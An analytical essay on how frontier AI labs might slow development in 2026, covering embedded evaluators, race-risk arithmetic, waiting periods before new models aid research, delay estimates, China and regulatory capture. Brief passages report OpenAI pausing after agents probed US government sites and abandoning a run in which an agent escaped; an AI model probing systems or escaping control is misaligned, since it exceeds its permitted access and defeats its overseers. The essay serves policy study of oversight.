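*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators. A lab would give a team from an outside organisation such as METR the kind of access its own employees have. The team would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for anyone else, and had started working with such evaluators by the end of November.

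Reports from evaluators would help Lab A estimate *b*, the chance of disaster if Lab B arrives first. Suppose that *b* is equally likely to be 40% or 10%, and that the other numbers are the same as in the first example in the previous section. If Lab A hurries without checking, the average risk of disaster is 18.7%. If it does all its safety work, the risk is 17.5%. If it learns the value of *b* before deciding, and hurries only when *b* is 40%, the risk is 16.6%. That is 0.9 percentage points lower than if it always does all its safety work, and 2.1 points lower than if it hurries without checking.

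Openness can backfire if two labs learn they are equally advanced and both cut safety work, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Evaluators could reduce this danger by publishing how careful a lab is without revealing how advanced it is. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents, which would make labs' reports easier to compare.

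### Promises and examples

Lab A can promise to slow down if its rivals do the same, and it loses almost nothing if they refuse. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that explains why such promises rarely lead to a slowdown. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the technical and political tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

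Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of rival labs responded to Amodei's first essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now runs the former xAI, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown but wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that labs need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of these statements named a limit, so nobody could later show that a lab had broken one.

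A lab may also influence its rivals by example. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that leading gives a lab more of this influence but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one of them towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts that a lab can set an example from second place, so the strategy gives Lab A only a weak reason to hurry.

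### Joining the rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter suggested that a typical trigger might be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

A leading lab can lengthen its lead by merging with its closest rival. Suppose Lab A leads Lab B by one month and a third lab by eight. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 1, Lab A has time for one month of safety work, and the chance of disaster is 92%. If Labs A and B merge, the nearest rival is eight months behind, so the merged lab has time for eight months of safety work and the chance falls to 33%. Sharing their chips could increase the lead further. But the merged lab would also have more power than either lab had alone,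 and competition law might forbid the merger.

The charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether the other project is careful enough, close enough and committed to the same values. OpenAI can therefore keep competing without clearly breaking its promise, and it has done so even though *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes Anthropic as at the forefront of development. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about merging the two companies, and that he declined. The board had just dismissed Altman and was looking for a new chief executive, so the approach is weak evidence of whether the clause would work in calmer times.

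### A common rule

Amodei's September plan has three steps towards a common rule. First, labs accept embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments help with this step because the law makes some of the coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a lab that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could make much longer (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part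 2"*). He also wants the government to be able to block a release, or even training and use inside a lab, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

A regulator would need to know when each waiting period began and which model it covered. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the lab send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights that identifies the model without revealing it. The lab could use that version only for safety tests for a set number of days after sending the hash, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when the lab needs the new model to stop a harmful one.

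Under this proposal, the lab could keep training the same model during the wait. If the rule also stopped training, labs would submit fewer versions for testing, and the algorithmic improvements made during the pause would cause a larger jump when training resumed. Other designs are stricter. annawang cites an AI Futures Project idea to let only models trained at least nine months earlier help with AI research. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power labs can use for such research.

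OpenAI's proposals are less specific so far. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks labs may need to slow down as AI does more of the research and monitoring becomes less reliable. In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by labs and governments, and promised concrete proposals for pacing "soon". On 30 November OpenAI proposed two principles: "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before labs pass each new capability threshold. It suggested tracking progress with perplexity, a measure closely related to pre-training loss.

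Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, thinks this amounts to having no limits. His criticism is fair as long as OpenAI gives no numbers, because an evolving limit could rise as fast as the models improve. OpenAI may find it hard to set numbers its rivals accept. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that the company will have difficulty getting every frontier developer to agree.

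The closest thing to a common rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord commits Google and SpaceX to something more definite than their leaders' remarks in September. Auditors could later help to enforce a waiting period, but the accord doesn't require one.

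### How much time the delays buy

Anthropic has started a shorter waiting period on its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

Two analyses estimate how much the waits would delay AI progress. Lifland's gives the median delay to full automation of AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence. Both use modelling from the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent.

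| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The rule applies to each new model, so the total delay is longer than a single wait. It is still modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but the delay to research would be shorter because work continues during each wait.

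Postponing a training run does even less if research continues. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The delayed run can presumably use whatever algorithms the lab discovers in the meantime.

Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" would let labs greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would add nearly that much time. Gan's calibrated model, in which a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, allows a rough estimate of their effect. If each month of delay lowered the chance by the same number of percentage points, 126 days would bring it to about 63% and 37 days to about 71%. By this estimate, a 60-day rule would be well worth having but would leave most of the risk.

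Häggström compares the labs to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop rather than slow down slightly because they don't know where the edge is. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland is closer to Häggström on how much delay is needed, but he welcomes the 14-day wait as practice for a longer one.

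### China and open models

American rules don't bind Chinese labs. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. President Trump rejects any general slowdown. After OpenAI's September pause, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

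Slowing American labs down would shrink their lead over Chinese labs, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it would also leave Chinese labs less to distil or steal. How much the lead shrinks depends on *f*, the share of American progress that passes to Chinese labs. Suppose the lead is six months and a 60-day rule delays American labs by 126 days. If *f* is zero, the lead shrinks to about eight weeks. If *f* is 0.5, Chinese labs slow down by 63 days as well, and the lead is still nearly four months.

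Open-weight models are a harder case because the best of them was only about three months behind the best closed model in December 2026. With a low *f*, it could catch up during a delay of 126 days. Anyone could then download it and use it for AI research without an auditor knowing. A waiting period this long is therefore safest when combined with other ways of keeping the lead. Amodei favours export controls and, according to Mowshowitz, wants Congress to pass three bills aimed at restraining China.

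Lifland instead concludes from the short lead that the United States can't slow down for long enough without China. He thinks many years of slower progress are necessary to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing. So far the two governments have agreed to share information about AI dangers and to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, but they have not agreed on any limit.

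### Who gains from a slowdown

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeals would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A leading lab might indeed like a rule that kept every lab in its current position.

Anthropic has since partly met the challenge, at its own expense. The waiting period is also a poor way to keep the labs in their current order. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a lab that is catching up would not have to wait, and the leader's advantage would shrink. Audits and embedded evaluators are more likely to help the leaders, because large companies can afford them more easily than small ones.

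Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues that a citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity, rather than labs or governments, should decide how fast frontier AI advances. The assembly would have no market share to protect, but it would still need governments to enforce its decision on the labs.

### Slowing down with rivals close behind

During its September pause, OpenAI also stopped running its latest models with tools, though ChatGPT and its other public services carried on. According to 千龙网, OpenAI abandoned the run in which an agent had escaped, and it planned a new run with stronger alignment measures. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

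OpenAI did not immediately lose its place because of these halts. On 23 October, after two pauses in three months, its GPT-6 Astra scored the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the index Willison cited, five points behind Anthropic's best model. But OpenAI had been developing Astra since before the first pause, so any setback from the pauses would show up in later models.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait, according to Parekh. They had fallen below their initial offer price the week before, and one morning's trading isn't enough to separate the effect of the announcement from that of other news. Still, the rise makes it harder for a lab's managers to claim that shareholders will never accept a six-week delay.

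It is less certain that Anthropic really slowed down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pre-training and would use the chips for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Kaplan's charts include an unreleased Anthropic model from November, so the company had a new model to work on. Embedded evaluators could compare the delay with the original schedule. Until somebody does, outsiders have only Amodei's word for how long the delay was.

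The autumn's delays are also weak evidence that a lab can hold back on its own, because OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within a few months of each other. Each lost less ground to the other than it would have by slowing down alone. OpenAI acted after accidents, when carrying on would have been hard to defend. Anthropic says no incident prompted its decision, so its delay is better evidence that a lab can choose to wait while rivals are close.

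Labs may abandon voluntary limits if competition gets stronger. Anthropic has already dropped one pledge to pause, partly because of competitors. Amodei now wants a federal law that sets a minimum standard, leaves states free to go further in most areas, and keeps companies liable for harm even if they comply. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic can end its experiment whenever it likes. The pressure to do so will be greatest if a rival releases a clearly better model before January.
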